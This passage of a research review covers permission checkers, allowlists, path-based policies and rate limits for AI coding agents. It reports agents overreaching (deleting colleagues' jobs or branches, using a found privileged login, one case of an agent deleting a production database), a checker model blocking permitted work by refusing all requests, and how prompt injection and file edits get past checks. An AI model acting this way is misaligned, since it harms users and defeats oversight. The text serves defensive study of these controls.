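Yan also tried a version in which a model allowed routine actions and referred the rest to the participant. The model referred all seven overreaching actions, but the participants approved 46% of them. A checker can therefore detect every overreaching action and still fail to prevent many of them if a person makes the final decision. Auto mode has the same problem when it falls back to manual approval.

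Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Also, if the safety systems flagged many auto mode sessions for trivial reasons, that would lower the percentage with serious harm without reducing the number of harmful sessions.

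### Attacks by outsiders

A checker also has to withstand people trying to get past it. Anthropic arranged a two-week trial with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the checker, and Apollo then retested it with attacks Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The gain on unseen attacks is good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it had been given. Anthropic did not report whether false blocks rose.

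Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Auto mode's checker accounts for little of this result, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the same models without any checker. That is about two successes in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced the full set.

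The automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked against GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time with the reviewer switched on. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these figures, and the new version may perform differently.

Ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent tests. If they usually end the same way, the result is closer to zero successes in 72, which is compatible with a success rate of up to about 4% on new scenarios of the same kind. Trajectory Labs also developed its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker who prepares specifically for the current product may do better. Rehberger, an outside security researcher, prepared such attacks later in August. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security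 Boundary* reports that they worked against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four out of five runs. Rehberger acknowledged that samples of five cannot establish a general success rate, but they do show that the risk is not zero.

Before Rehberger's tests appeared, the programmer Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking humans for approval, but wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection result. Willison preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

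### Requests that leave the limits unstated

Independent researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found much higher miss rates when they tested auto mode on vague requests. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, described in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, has 128 requests to cancel old computing jobs, restart services, or delete stored files or branches (parallel versions of a program's code). Some requests name the exact target, and others only hint at it. Each test environment contains both objects the agent may change and similar ones it must leave alone, such as a colleague's job with nearly the same name.

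Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 forbidden actions, a miss rate of 81%. The classifier never examined 51 of the allowed actions because they were edits to files in the project folder, which the fixed rules allow. The test environments kept their lists of jobs and stored files in that folder, and an agent that could not find the usual command often edited the list instead. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was using whatever tool was available, not trying to evade the check.

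The classifier also did poorly on the actions it did examine. It allowed 64 of 91 forbidden actions (70%) and blocked 22 of 69 permitted ones (32%). Anthropic cites deleting branches after a vague request as an example of what auto mode should stop, yet 17 of the 22 forbidden branch deletions went through. The agent safely completed 29.7% of tasks without any permission check and only 32.8% with auto mode.

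In November Yang and colleagues ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. Each checker judged only its own agent's actions, so the figures can't be used to rank the products.

| Product | Forbidden actions blocked | Permitted actions blocked |
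|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 11 of 24 (46%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 6 of 84 (7%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 7 of 35 (20%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three checkers blocked a much larger share of forbidden actions than of permitted ones, as a useful checker would. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, and Codex and Qwen Code blocked permitted actions slightly more often than forbidden ones.

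Using stronger models did not reliably improve the checks. When the researchers sent the same requests to a more capable model from each company, misses rose slightly for Codex and Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from ten of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage. Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block, so false blocks also rose, from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions.

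### Rules the checkers never received

The high miss rates on AmPermBench are consistent with Anthropic's experiment with human testers, in which auto mode caught 89% of the planted commands and missed 11%. Those commands were clearly dangerous from their text, whereas a command to cancel a colleague's job looks just like a command to cancel one's own. The 17% miss rate that Anthropic reported on real overreach lies between these results, which fits the company's finding that its checker usually recognises danger but misjudges what the user has permitted.

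AmPermBench arguably judged the checkers by rules that nobody had given them. Ji and colleagues maintain that the limits follow mechanically from each request. A user who asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" has permitted it to cancel only that user's jobs for that ticket. But some versions of the request drop the word "my", and the benchmark still forbids touching other people's jobs. Yang and colleagues likewise found that nearly all the forbidden actions they recorded broke unstated rules.

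To test the objection, they added the missing rule to each request and showed the checkers the same actions again. When the task was to delete old files, the added rule allowed the agent to delete only files in the development area that belonged to a user called Alex and to one part of the software.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
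|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Misses and false blocks both fell in all three products, although the change in Codex's false blocks could be chance. Lowering a threshold could not have reduced both. The original rates differ a little from those in the live tests because a checker does not always give the same answer twice. Given the same 24 actions on three occasions, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

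The objection is largely right about the cause of the misses. The checkers could apply most of the rules once they had them, and the 54–93% should not be read as their error rate on clear instructions. But the objection does not fully excuse the checkers. Under the standard in Anthropic's instructions, an agent may not act on a target it picked itself until the user approves that target, even if the user has stated no rule about ownership. The colleague whose job disappears is also harmed just as much when the rule is unwritten. A checker that cannot tell whether an action is permitted can ask the user, but Yang and colleagues did not measure how often it would have to.

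The researchers also reran the 128 tasks with the scope rule included in each request. None of the three agents then proposed an out-of-scope action, so no checker had to stop one. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

This improvement makes it harder to design a fair test. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Overeager Coding Agents* that an agent told its exact limits no longer has to infer them, so a test that states them can't show how the agent behaves when a user leaves them out. In their paired tests, Claude Code never overreached when the request stated what it was permitted to do, but overreached 17.1% of the time when the request didn't.

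An agent given a vague request can do serious damage. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 69 kinds of task based on documented incidents and known software behaviour, and varied how clearly each request stated the action, the target and the possible damage. With no approval step, agents that acted went beyond the intended target or scope in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Warnings that a mistake would affect a shared system barely reduced their willingness to act. The researchers cite an incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent reportedly working on a test system deleted the production database and its backups.

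Getting users to state their limits in advance may be hard. Yan had one group of participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they left most decisions until the action came up, and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. The group blocked only about 40% of overreach, less than the 59.6% blocked by participants who were asked to approve each action.

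An organisation can instead write the rules once for all its users. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) compared checkers that received only definitions of the rules with checkers that also received examples. Examples improved detection and reduced false alarms in all twelve models. In eleven of them, the detection rate rose from 79–89% to 95–99%. But such rules still have to match what each user is entitled to change. Yang and colleagues took theirs from the benchmark's answer key, so their study doesn't show how well a checker would do with incomplete or wrong rules.

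Even with complete rules, 8–26% of forbidden actions were approved. Codex rates how far the user has authorised an action and how risky it is, and a low risk rating can outweigh missing permission. In one run where the scope was stated, it rated 30 actions low on authorisation and medium on risk, and approved 16 of them.

### Facts that the command does not show

To enforce a rule that an agent may cancel only Alex's jobs, a checker needs information about which jobs are Alex's. The agent usually gets this from an earlier tool result, which the checkers in Claude Code and Qwen Code do not read. Yang and colleagues used a common test procedure across nine models and found that checkers with the rules but no tool results missed 60% of forbidden job cancellations, compared with 4% when tool results were added. Across all the tasks, tool results did not reduce misses under the original requests,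 because information about a job's owner is of little use to a checker without a rule that makes ownership matter.

Anthropic withholds tool results from its checker to keep planted text away from it. A checker that sees tool results can identify the target of an action more reliably, but an attacker can then use them to put text in front of it. Giving the checker only selected facts, such as who owns a job, may be a reasonable compromise if those facts come from a source that neither the agent nor outsiders can alter.

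Sometimes the earlier results do not contain the answer either. A command that runs a program from the project folder does not show what the program does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command to clear out and rebuild a project. It deletes temporary files in one folder and the source code in another, because a file in the folder determines what "clean" means.

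Researchers built 102 tasks in which a command runs a tool that destroys a file, and paired each with a harmless task that uses the same command. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the dangerous tasks with no approval step and in 62.7% with Claude Code's auto mode. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 19.7% and 14.8%. The researchers ran auto mode with models from other companies, so these rates don't apply to ordinary Claude Code use. But any model that reads only the text of a command would have the same difficulty telling the dangerous tasks from the harmless ones.

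Their own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, with no network connection, and records what changes. A language model then compares these changes with the request. If it approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why. Replacing auto mode's classifier in Claude Code with Caper cut harm in the hidden-tool tasks from 62.7% to 6.9%. Standalone Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins, while the same model without the record of changes blocked 61.8%.

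Caper can only undo what happens inside the copy, so it suits changes to files better than emails or payments. It adds little delay, with a median approval time of 3.2 seconds, about the same as for the model without the record. None of the tests included an attacker who designs a program to behave well while the system monitors it.

### A text classifier applied to actions

Checkers also make mistakes when their training does not match the material they judge. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a system that separates the model that plans actions from the software that carries them out. Every proposed action passes first through fixed rules, then pattern rules and a small classifier, and in doubtful cases a language model or a person. Fokou tested the checks by sending them 280 harmful tool calls directly, as if an attacker had taken full control of the agent, along with 50 ordinary software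 development actions.

| Configuration | Harmful actions blocked | Ordinary actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Default | 277 of 280 (98.9%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| Maximum security | 280 of 280 (100%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

The maximum security configuration applies the small classifier to every kind of action. The default skips it for seven kinds, including writing files, sending emails and making web requests, and sends those to the language model instead. Applying the classifier to every kind of action caught the last three attacks but also wrongly blocked 18 of 50 ordinary actions.

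Fourteen of the 18 blocks came from the classifier, which was trained to recognise prompt injection in text. The emails and files that an agent is about to write differ from that training material, and the classifier labelled these harmless actions as attacks with a confidence of 1.00. Raising the threshold would not have helped, because 1.00 is the highest possible score. Fokou suggests retraining the classifier on labelled examples of agents' actions. The other four blocks came from the language model, which judges each action without access to the conversation or the task, so it could not determine the purpose of some commands. Fokou attributes these four blocks to variation between runs rather than to the stricter settings.

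The default configuration's near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Fokou added rules after early tests exposed gaps, before reporting these results, so the checks were partly fitted to the attacks used to test them. There were no false blocks in 50 actions, but the true rate could still be about 6%, which would interrupt a busy agent many times a day.

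## Withheld tools and rules about sequences of actions

The strictest control inside an agent's software is to withhold a tool from the agent. An action check then has no uses of that tool to misclassify, but the user also loses the legitimate uses.

Engineers usually withhold tools with an allowlist, which names the only tools an agent may use. The software can leave other tools out of the list it sends to the model, refuse any call to them, or do both. Only refusing the calls guarantees that the agent can't use those tools, because models sometimes call tools that weren't on the list they received.

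Even then, the guarantee covers only the tool itself, because an agent with access to a command line can often do what the missing tool would have done. Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, describe one agent framework whose shell commands ran on the host computer without passing through their control.

### A written rule and an enforced one

Software teams often write restrictions for a coding agent in a text file that the agent reads along with its task. The agent may follow these restrictions, but no program enforces them. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) set out to compare such a file with an enforced block.

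Three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model) worked on small projects that each contained one of four temptations. In some, a server refused the agent's request, but an older address marked "do not use" would have worked. In others, the agent's login failed, and a more powerful one was in a nearby file, alongside instructions for deleting data. The remaining projects contained either a planted instruction to send an access token elsewhere or a recommendation to install an invented software package.

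Each agent faced each temptation in five projects under three conditions: with no rules file, with a file that included a rule against the temptation, and with a neutral file of similar length. Dhuri switched off the agents' own permission prompts. For the first three temptations, a simple program called a gate could block requests on a fixed list before they reached the server.

| Condition | Gate | Runs | Runs with a forbidden request | Runs where one reached the server |
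|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No rules file | On | 45 | 3 | 0 |
| Rules file | On | 45 | 2 | 0 |
| Neutral file | Off | 45 | 7 | 7 |

The gate's perfect record is unsurprising, since it blocks whatever is on its list. The two runs in which an agent tried something its rules file prohibited are more informative. In one, the agent sent seven requests to the deletion address, then noted in its closing message that the file required a second person's confirmation. OpenCode made all the forbidden requests behind the gate, while Claude Code and Codex made none in 60 gated runs.

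The experiment can't show how much the written rule helped. Dhuri had planned to run the first two conditions without the gate as well, but a script error left it on, and the difference between three attempts and two could easily be chance. One hint that the file changed behaviour is that in all five runs without it, OpenCode used the powerful login it had found, but with the file it tried to use that kind of login in only one run. The gate blocked that attempt.

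The file also made Codex worse at a separate set of ordinary programming tasks, where it passed 99.0% of hidden tests without the file and 67.7% with it. The file required certain requests to carry an identifying key, and Codex added that requirement to parts of the program where the task did not call for it. The pass rates of three other agents changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. An agent can therefore ignore a written rule or apply it too widely. A gate avoids both problems, but somebody must be able to list the forbidden requests in advance.

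### Why the order of steps matters

Allowlists and fixed lists of forbidden requests check one call at a time. Kaptein and colleagues argue that such controls cannot enforce some of the rules that organisations care about most.

Their first premise is that some sequences of actions break a rule even though no single step does. The second is that a check that examines only the proposed step gives the same result whatever the agent did before. So if a harmful sequence and a harmless one end in the same step, the check must allow that step in both cases or block it in both.

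Suppose a company forbids its agents to send outsiders anything learned from the customer database. An agent proposes to email a business partner the sentence "Demand is strongest in the north." The email is a leak if the agent worked this out from the customer database, but not if it took it from a public market report, even though the text and the address are the same in both cases.

| What the agent does | Permitted? | Email tool withheld | Database tool withheld | Both tools available | Rule about the path |
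|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a public report, then emails the partner | Yes | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reads the database, then writes an internal note | Yes | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reads the database, then emails the partner | No | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |

Only the rule about the path gets all three cases right. The argument is sound, but it applies only when the final steps are the same. If the email contained a list of customers' names, a filter that read only the email could still catch it.

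### The policy function

Kaptein and colleagues write each policy as a function of four inputs:

*π*(*A*, *P*, *s*, *Σ*) = the probability that action *s* violates the policy

*A* is the agent, *P* is its path so far, *s* is the action it proposes, and *Σ* is a record of relevant facts from across the organisation, such as which other agents have read confidential data. The same inputs must give the same output, so an auditor can reproduce any decision.

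A tool ban fits this form:

*π* = 0 if the type of action *s* is on agent *A*'s allowed list, and 1 otherwise

The path *P* and the record *Σ* have no effect on the result. The rule in the database example does use the path:

*π* = 1 if *s* sends something outside the company and *P* includes a read of the customer database, and 0 otherwise

The software can set a flag when the agent reads the database and check the flag before any outgoing message, so it doesn't have to reread the whole path each time. A graded version scores each outgoing message by dividing the sensitivity rating of the most confidential data the agent has read by the highest possible rating. If the company rates customer records 3 out of 4 and the agent has read nothing more sensitive, every outgoing message after it reads them scores 0.75.

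An organisation with many policies combines their scores into the probability that an action violates at least one:

*v* = 1 − (1 − *π*₁)(1 − *π*₂)…(1 − *π*ₙ)

Ten policies that each give a score of 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, so the system may block an action that no single policy would block. The combined score is also correct only if violations of different policies are independent and the individual scores are true probabilities. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has the data to calibrate the scores.

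The paper contains no experiment. Kaptein and Khan work for Kyvvu, a company developing a policy engine of this kind, and the paper presents that engine as its example. Neither fact weakens the logical argument, but evidence that such rules work in practice has to come from elsewhere.

### Objections to rules about paths

Many action checks already look at earlier steps. Claude Code's auto mode reads the agent's previous tool calls, so it could detect that the agent queried a database before sending an email. The argument is therefore an objection to tool bans and single-message filters, but not to action checks in general. Claude Code's checker is inconsistent, though, which a fixed rule would avoid.

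A rule about sequences of actions can also be nearly as imprecise as a ban. In the quarterly report task, a rule against outside emails after a database read would block what the employee wanted and a later email that only suggested a meeting date. Kaptein and colleagues would let a person approve the email, but that depends on the reviewer paying attention. A more precise rule would require information about what the user asked for or where the email's content came from.

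Several agents can also split a path. One reads the database and passes a summary to another, which sends the email, so neither agent's own path contains both steps. The shared record *Σ* is meant to catch this, but it works only when one system watches both agents. Kaptein and colleagues leave open how much of a helper agent's history should pass back to the agent that called it. Kyvvu's shared record updates with a delay, so it may miss violations when many agents act at once.

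*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) lets an agent delegate to a helper only permissions that the agent itself already holds. The helper therefore cannot gain broader permissions through delegation, but agents can still pass information to one another.

Writing the rules also takes work. Kaptein and colleagues suggest templates that compliance staff can fill in without programming. They also recommend that an organisation first run each new rule without blocking anything, to see what it would have stopped.

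### Rules written in advance

AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a small language for writing rules about agents. Each rule has an event, a condition and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, if the recipient is not a family member, the software asks the user to confirm. Conditions can refer to the agent's earlier steps.

The researchers gave a coding agent 750 risky requests, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk, and wrote one rule for each kind. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). The share rises to 91% without two kinds of risk for which the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs and let 58 run because those programs would do no harm. The test included no ordinary coding tasks, so it doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt normal work.

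A test with household robot tasks did include safe ones. The rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. That is a good trade-off, but the researchers knew the hazards when they wrote the rules.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules, which caught 87% of risky code in cases the model had not seen. Some rules were too narrow and protected only the sensitive files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as a rule meant to prevent dangerous pouring of liquids that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

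### A tool list for each task

A fixed allowlist has to include every tool the agent might need for any task. Sidik and Rokach's system, AgentWarden, gives each task its own list. A small model reads the user's first message and assigns the session to one of six types. An agent summarising a document received four tools instead of 15. Another part of the system checks each call and always blocks a few dangerous tools.

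In a test of AgentWarden with 400 harmless and 100 adversarial tasks, no attack succeeded. This was only partly due to AgentWarden, which blocked 38 of the adversarial tasks. The agent's own model refused another 54, and the other eight led to no dangerous tool calls. AgentWarden also blocked about 22 harmless attempts to write files, roughly a fifth of its 117 blocks.

AgentWarden did much worse against the prompt injections in AgentDojo, where attacks succeeded 90.3% of the time without it and 88.9% with it. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell slightly, from 90.7% to 89.7%. Sidik and Rokach attribute the poor result to the attacks arriving in tool results, while AgentWarden controls tool calls. But an attack still needs a tool call to move money or send data. A likelier explanation is that the attackers used ordinary tools that AgentWarden allowed.

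Sidik and Rokach also tried to learn the best tool list for each task by trial and error, with a penalty for offering tools the agent did not use. In production tests, both trained versions offered only one tool, memory search, for every kind of task. Few attacks could succeed against an agent with only that tool, but it could do hardly any work. AgentWarden now detects this failure and returns to handwritten lists.

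### Rules about a tool's inputs

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts which tools an agent has and how it may use them. For example, a rule might allow messages only to Alice. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before it receives any outside material, and proposes changes as the agent gathers more information.

A separate program then checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. Changes that only narrow the agent's permissions take effect immediately, but someone has to approve any change that adds a permission. Each rule applies to a single call, but earlier calls still affect what is allowed because their results can change the rules.

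The table gives Shi and colleagues' results with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and on ASB, another collection of attacks. The task completion figures come from a summary in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026).

| | No control | Progent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacks that succeeded, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Attacks that succeeded, ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| Tasks completed without an attack, AgentDojo | 79.4% | 76.3% |
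| Tasks completed under attack, AgentDojo | 54.0% | 61.3% |

Progent made the agent slightly less useful in normal conditions but more useful under attack, probably because a blocked agent can return to its user's task. Shi and colleagues also tested a method that chooses whole tools for each task and ignores their inputs. It let more attacks through than Progent and reduced the agent's usefulness more. The AgentWarden and Progent experiments used different models, so their final attack rates are not directly comparable. Still, Progent eliminated about 97% of the successful attacks on AgentDojo, while AgentWarden eliminated less than 2%.

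Progent's low attack rate depended more on the language model writing good rules than on the formal guarantee, because the software in these tests approved every added permission automatically, to imitate a careless user. The first set of rules alone reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. When a person reviewed those rules and every added permission, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of rule changes added a permission, so this review may be manageable.

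Progent can't stop an attack that needs only the permissions the task requires, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that hostile text in a tool result could lead the system to loosen its own rules.

There is little evidence on how well rules of this kind hold up against attackers who adapt to them. *guardscope* (2026) identifies only one published test, in which Progent withstood a single type of attack. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from the enforced rules (gates) it tested.

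### Rules that use earlier results

If a user asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week", the allowlist has to include the tool for sending money, which would let a hijacked agent send any amount to anyone. Nobody can write a rule that names the right recipient before the task starts, because the agent hasn't yet looked up who that is.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system developed mainly at Google, solves this with rules that refer to earlier results. The agent must first list the past week's transactions, and can then send money only to a sender and in an amount on that list. A language model writes these rules from the user's request and the tools' documentation.

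To test the rules, the researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether any route to the attacker's goal remained. Sapien ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, it ruled out 62–85%, about twice as many as allowlists did. The agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did without restrictions. This is the best evidence so far that the sequence of actions matters, since it compares rules that use the sequence with allowlists that ignore it. But Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a vague request still produces loose rules.

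The system that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built can forbid combinations of permissions. For example, a company could stop an agent that has gained access to customer data from gaining access to outside email in the same session. The system can also require the recipient of a payment to come from a trusted source, such as the user's request. With GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded on either of two benchmarks, and the share of tasks completed under attack stayed within 4.2 percentage points of the unprotected agent's. However, the researchers wrote the rules for the benchmarks' tools, and a mistake in the rules would undermine the protection.

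How much these rules reduce an agent's usefulness also depends on what happens after a block. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that helps a blocked agent find a permitted way to finish its task. The agent completed only 35.0% of tasks in a simulated company when the researchers removed the plans that tell it how to recover, and 56.5% when they instead removed its ability to continue in a separate branch. No attack succeeded in either case, so the lost work did not make the agent measurably safer.

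## Rate limits and budgets

A rate limit only counts actions, so it has no classifier to fool and needs no information about who owns a database. But it allows some harm before it takes effect. The amount of harm depends on the limit's settings and on how long people take to notice and stop a misbehaving agent.

### The token bucket

Engineers often build rate limits with an algorithm called the token bucket. These tokens are permissions to act, not the fragments of text that providers count to measure usage. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens, and the software adds new ones at a steady rate *r*. Each action uses one token. When the bucket is empty, the software refuses further actions or makes them wait.

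An agent with a full bucket of 20 tokens and a refill rate of ten a minute can take 20 actions at once and then one every six seconds. If it pauses for two minutes, the bucket fills up again. This kind of limit suits agents because they often work in bursts.

Over any period *T*, an agent can use the tokens that were in the bucket at the start (at most *b*) and those that the software added during the period (at most *rT*). So

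number of actions ≤ *b* + *rT*

A simpler method counts the actions in each clock minute and resets to zero when the next begins. Under a limit of ten a minute, an agent could take ten actions in the last second of one minute and ten more in the first second of the next.

### How much harm a limit allows

Suppose that each action of a misbehaving agent does harm *h*, and that it takes time *T* to notice the agent and stop it. Then

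total harm ≤ *h*(*b* + *rT*)

Someone who runs agents under *k* separate identities gets *k* buckets, so the limit on total harm becomes *kh*(*b* + *rT*). The first row of the table uses a bucket of 20, a refill rate of 10 a minute and a response time of 30 minutes. Each other row changes one of these values.

| | Most actions, one account | Most actions, 50 accounts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting case | 320 | 16,000 |
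| Bucket holds 10 instead of 20 | 310 | 15,500 |
| Refill rate of 5 a minute | 170 | 8,500 |
| Response time of 15 minutes | 170 | 8,500 |
| Response time of 48 hours | 28,820 | 1,441,000 |

The size of the bucket hardly matters here. The refill rate and the response time matter equally, because the formula multiplies them. A company that can't halve the refill rate without disrupting legitimate work can get the same reduction by responding twice as fast. The limit does little if nobody checks the logs over a weekend.

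The formula treats the response time as fixed, which is reasonable if somebody checks the logs every half hour. But people often notice harm only because it has built up. If a company discovers a spamming agent after 500 messages, halving the refill rate roughly doubles the time to discovery, and the agent still sends 500 messages before it is discovered. The lower rate reduces only the number of messages sent between discovery and shutdown.

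A budget limits the harm an agent can do on a task, no matter how long it goes unchecked. If each action can do at most *h* harm, an agent limited to *B* actions can do at most *hB*. However, the budget will also stop a legitimate task that needs more than *B* actions, and it offers little protection if the agent can start a new task with a fresh budget.

Limits also make action checks stronger, because they restrict retries, as the block count that ends Claude Code's auto mode does.

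### One deletion, or a thousand slow accounts

An agent can delete a company's only customer database in one action, so a rate limit that allows even one deletion allows the whole loss. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes controls for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. Under these controls, an agent needs human approval to delete anything in development or testing and can't delete anything in the live system, so the paper doesn't rely on rate limits to prevent such a loss.

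For some large single actions, it can help to limit the total size of the actions instead of their number. A limit of 20 payments an hour allows one payment of a million dollars, while a limit of $1,000 an hour does not. Similarly, a company could limit how many customer records leave its network instead of how many emails do. This works if the software can measure the size of an action before it happens, which is hard for an agent with a command line because one command can delete a thousand files and still count as one call.

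An attacker can also get past a rate limit by spreading slow activity across many accounts. Someone with 1,000 accounts that each send one message an hour sends 24,000 messages a day, yet no account comes near a limit of ten messages a minute, or even six an hour. A limit on each account therefore works only as well as the operator can stop people from opening more accounts, although a stricter limit forces an attacker to obtain more of them.

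The operator can instead set one shared limit on whatever it wants to protect. If a mail server accepts at most 5,000 messages a day from all outside senders combined, an attacker can't exceed that limit by using more accounts. But the attacker can use up the allowance and shut everyone else out. A shared limit is better suited to something that few people legitimately need to do often, such as restarting a particular server.

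Rate limits are useful against spam, password guessing, overloaded services and runaway bills, where each action does little damage and the total grows with the number of actions. They do almost nothing to prevent harm from a leaked secret or the loss of data that has no backup, because the first action does most of the harm. Fraud falls in between, since a limit can reduce the number of victims but not how much each one loses.

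### Budgets and automatic cut-offs

Podala Narasimha describes an agent that keeps restarting a failing program. The fault is in a database that the program depends on, so the restarts make things worse. The agent has permission for every restart. Podala Narasimha considers such loops the most likely harm in practice because they don't require an attacker.

The proposed design gives each agent and each session budgets for tool calls, changes within a given period, model tokens and money. A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces these budgets, so the agent can't raise its own limits. The design also limits the number of changes to any one object, which would end the restart loop after a fixed number of attempts.

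A circuit breaker can stop the agent earlier. It cuts the agent off and hands over to a person when the agent repeatedly fails to repair the same object, when the access rules repeatedly block it, or when a change does not improve the problem that prompted it. This shortens the response time *T* in the harm formula, because software can detect within a few actions what a person might take half an hour to see. A circuit breaker also takes into account whether the actions work, which a plain count ignores. Ten restarts are good work if each fixes a different fault, but three that fix nothing suggest that the agent has misunderstood the problem.

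All of this is only a design. Podala Narasimha proposes experiments to measure how much harm it would prevent and how often it would interrupt useful work, but reports no measurements of either.

### Budgets based on earlier tasks

A budget needs to be large enough for legitimate work but small enough to stop misuse. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), many of whom work at the AI search company Perplexity, set budgets from records of similar tasks. Their system, also called RATION, groups past tasks by purpose and records how many tool calls each one took, how many of those calls changed data or contacted outsiders, and how many tokens the agent used. It then sets a threshold for each quantity that 95% of ordinary runs did not exceed.

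RATION also has a language model extract limits from the user's request, such as at most three emails or at most $200 per transfer. A simple program then does the counting and makes the decisions, so text planted in a web page can't change those decisions by manipulating a model.

The program blocks any call that breaks a limit from the user's request. When the agent crosses one of the thresholds based on past tasks, the program only holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider. The threshold then rises by half, so one that starts at 10 changes goes to 15, then to about 22 and 34. An agent that chooses to proceed each time can continue indefinitely, so these thresholds do not cap harm as a true budget would.

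Each of RATION's three thresholds is set so that about 5% of ordinary runs exceed it. If new tasks resemble the old ones, between about 5% and 15% of harmless tasks should trigger at least one threshold. A hard stop would make all of those tasks fail, but RATION only pauses the agent, which can then propose the same call again.

Du and colleagues tested RATION against prompt injection, switching on its controls one after another. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in telecom tasks from the DTap benchmark and in AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks.

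| Controls switched on | Attacks that succeeded, DTap telecom | Attacks that succeeded, AgentDyn | Tasks completed under attack, AgentDyn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Limits on single actions, from the request | 17.2% | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| + limits on totals, from the request | 14.7% | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| + list of allowed tools | 6.4% | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| + thresholds from past tasks | 6.4% | 1.4% | 57.3% |

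Most of the protection came from rules about single actions, such as which address an email may go to. The two controls that track totals contributed about a third of the improvement on AgentDyn and only 7% on the telecom tasks. Those shares depend partly on the order in which the researchers switched the controls on, because the last control can stop only the attacks that the others missed.

On the telecom tasks, thresholds set from past tasks stopped no further attacks, but the agent completed slightly more of its work under attack (79.2% of tasks, up from 77.0%). On AgentDyn, they stopped most of the remaining attacks, but the agent completed fewer tasks under attack. Counting calls and tokens works against prompt injection when the attacker's task adds noticeably to the agent's work, and Du and colleagues found more of both in attacked runs on AgentDyn. An attack that needs only one ordinary-looking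 call would hardly change the totals.

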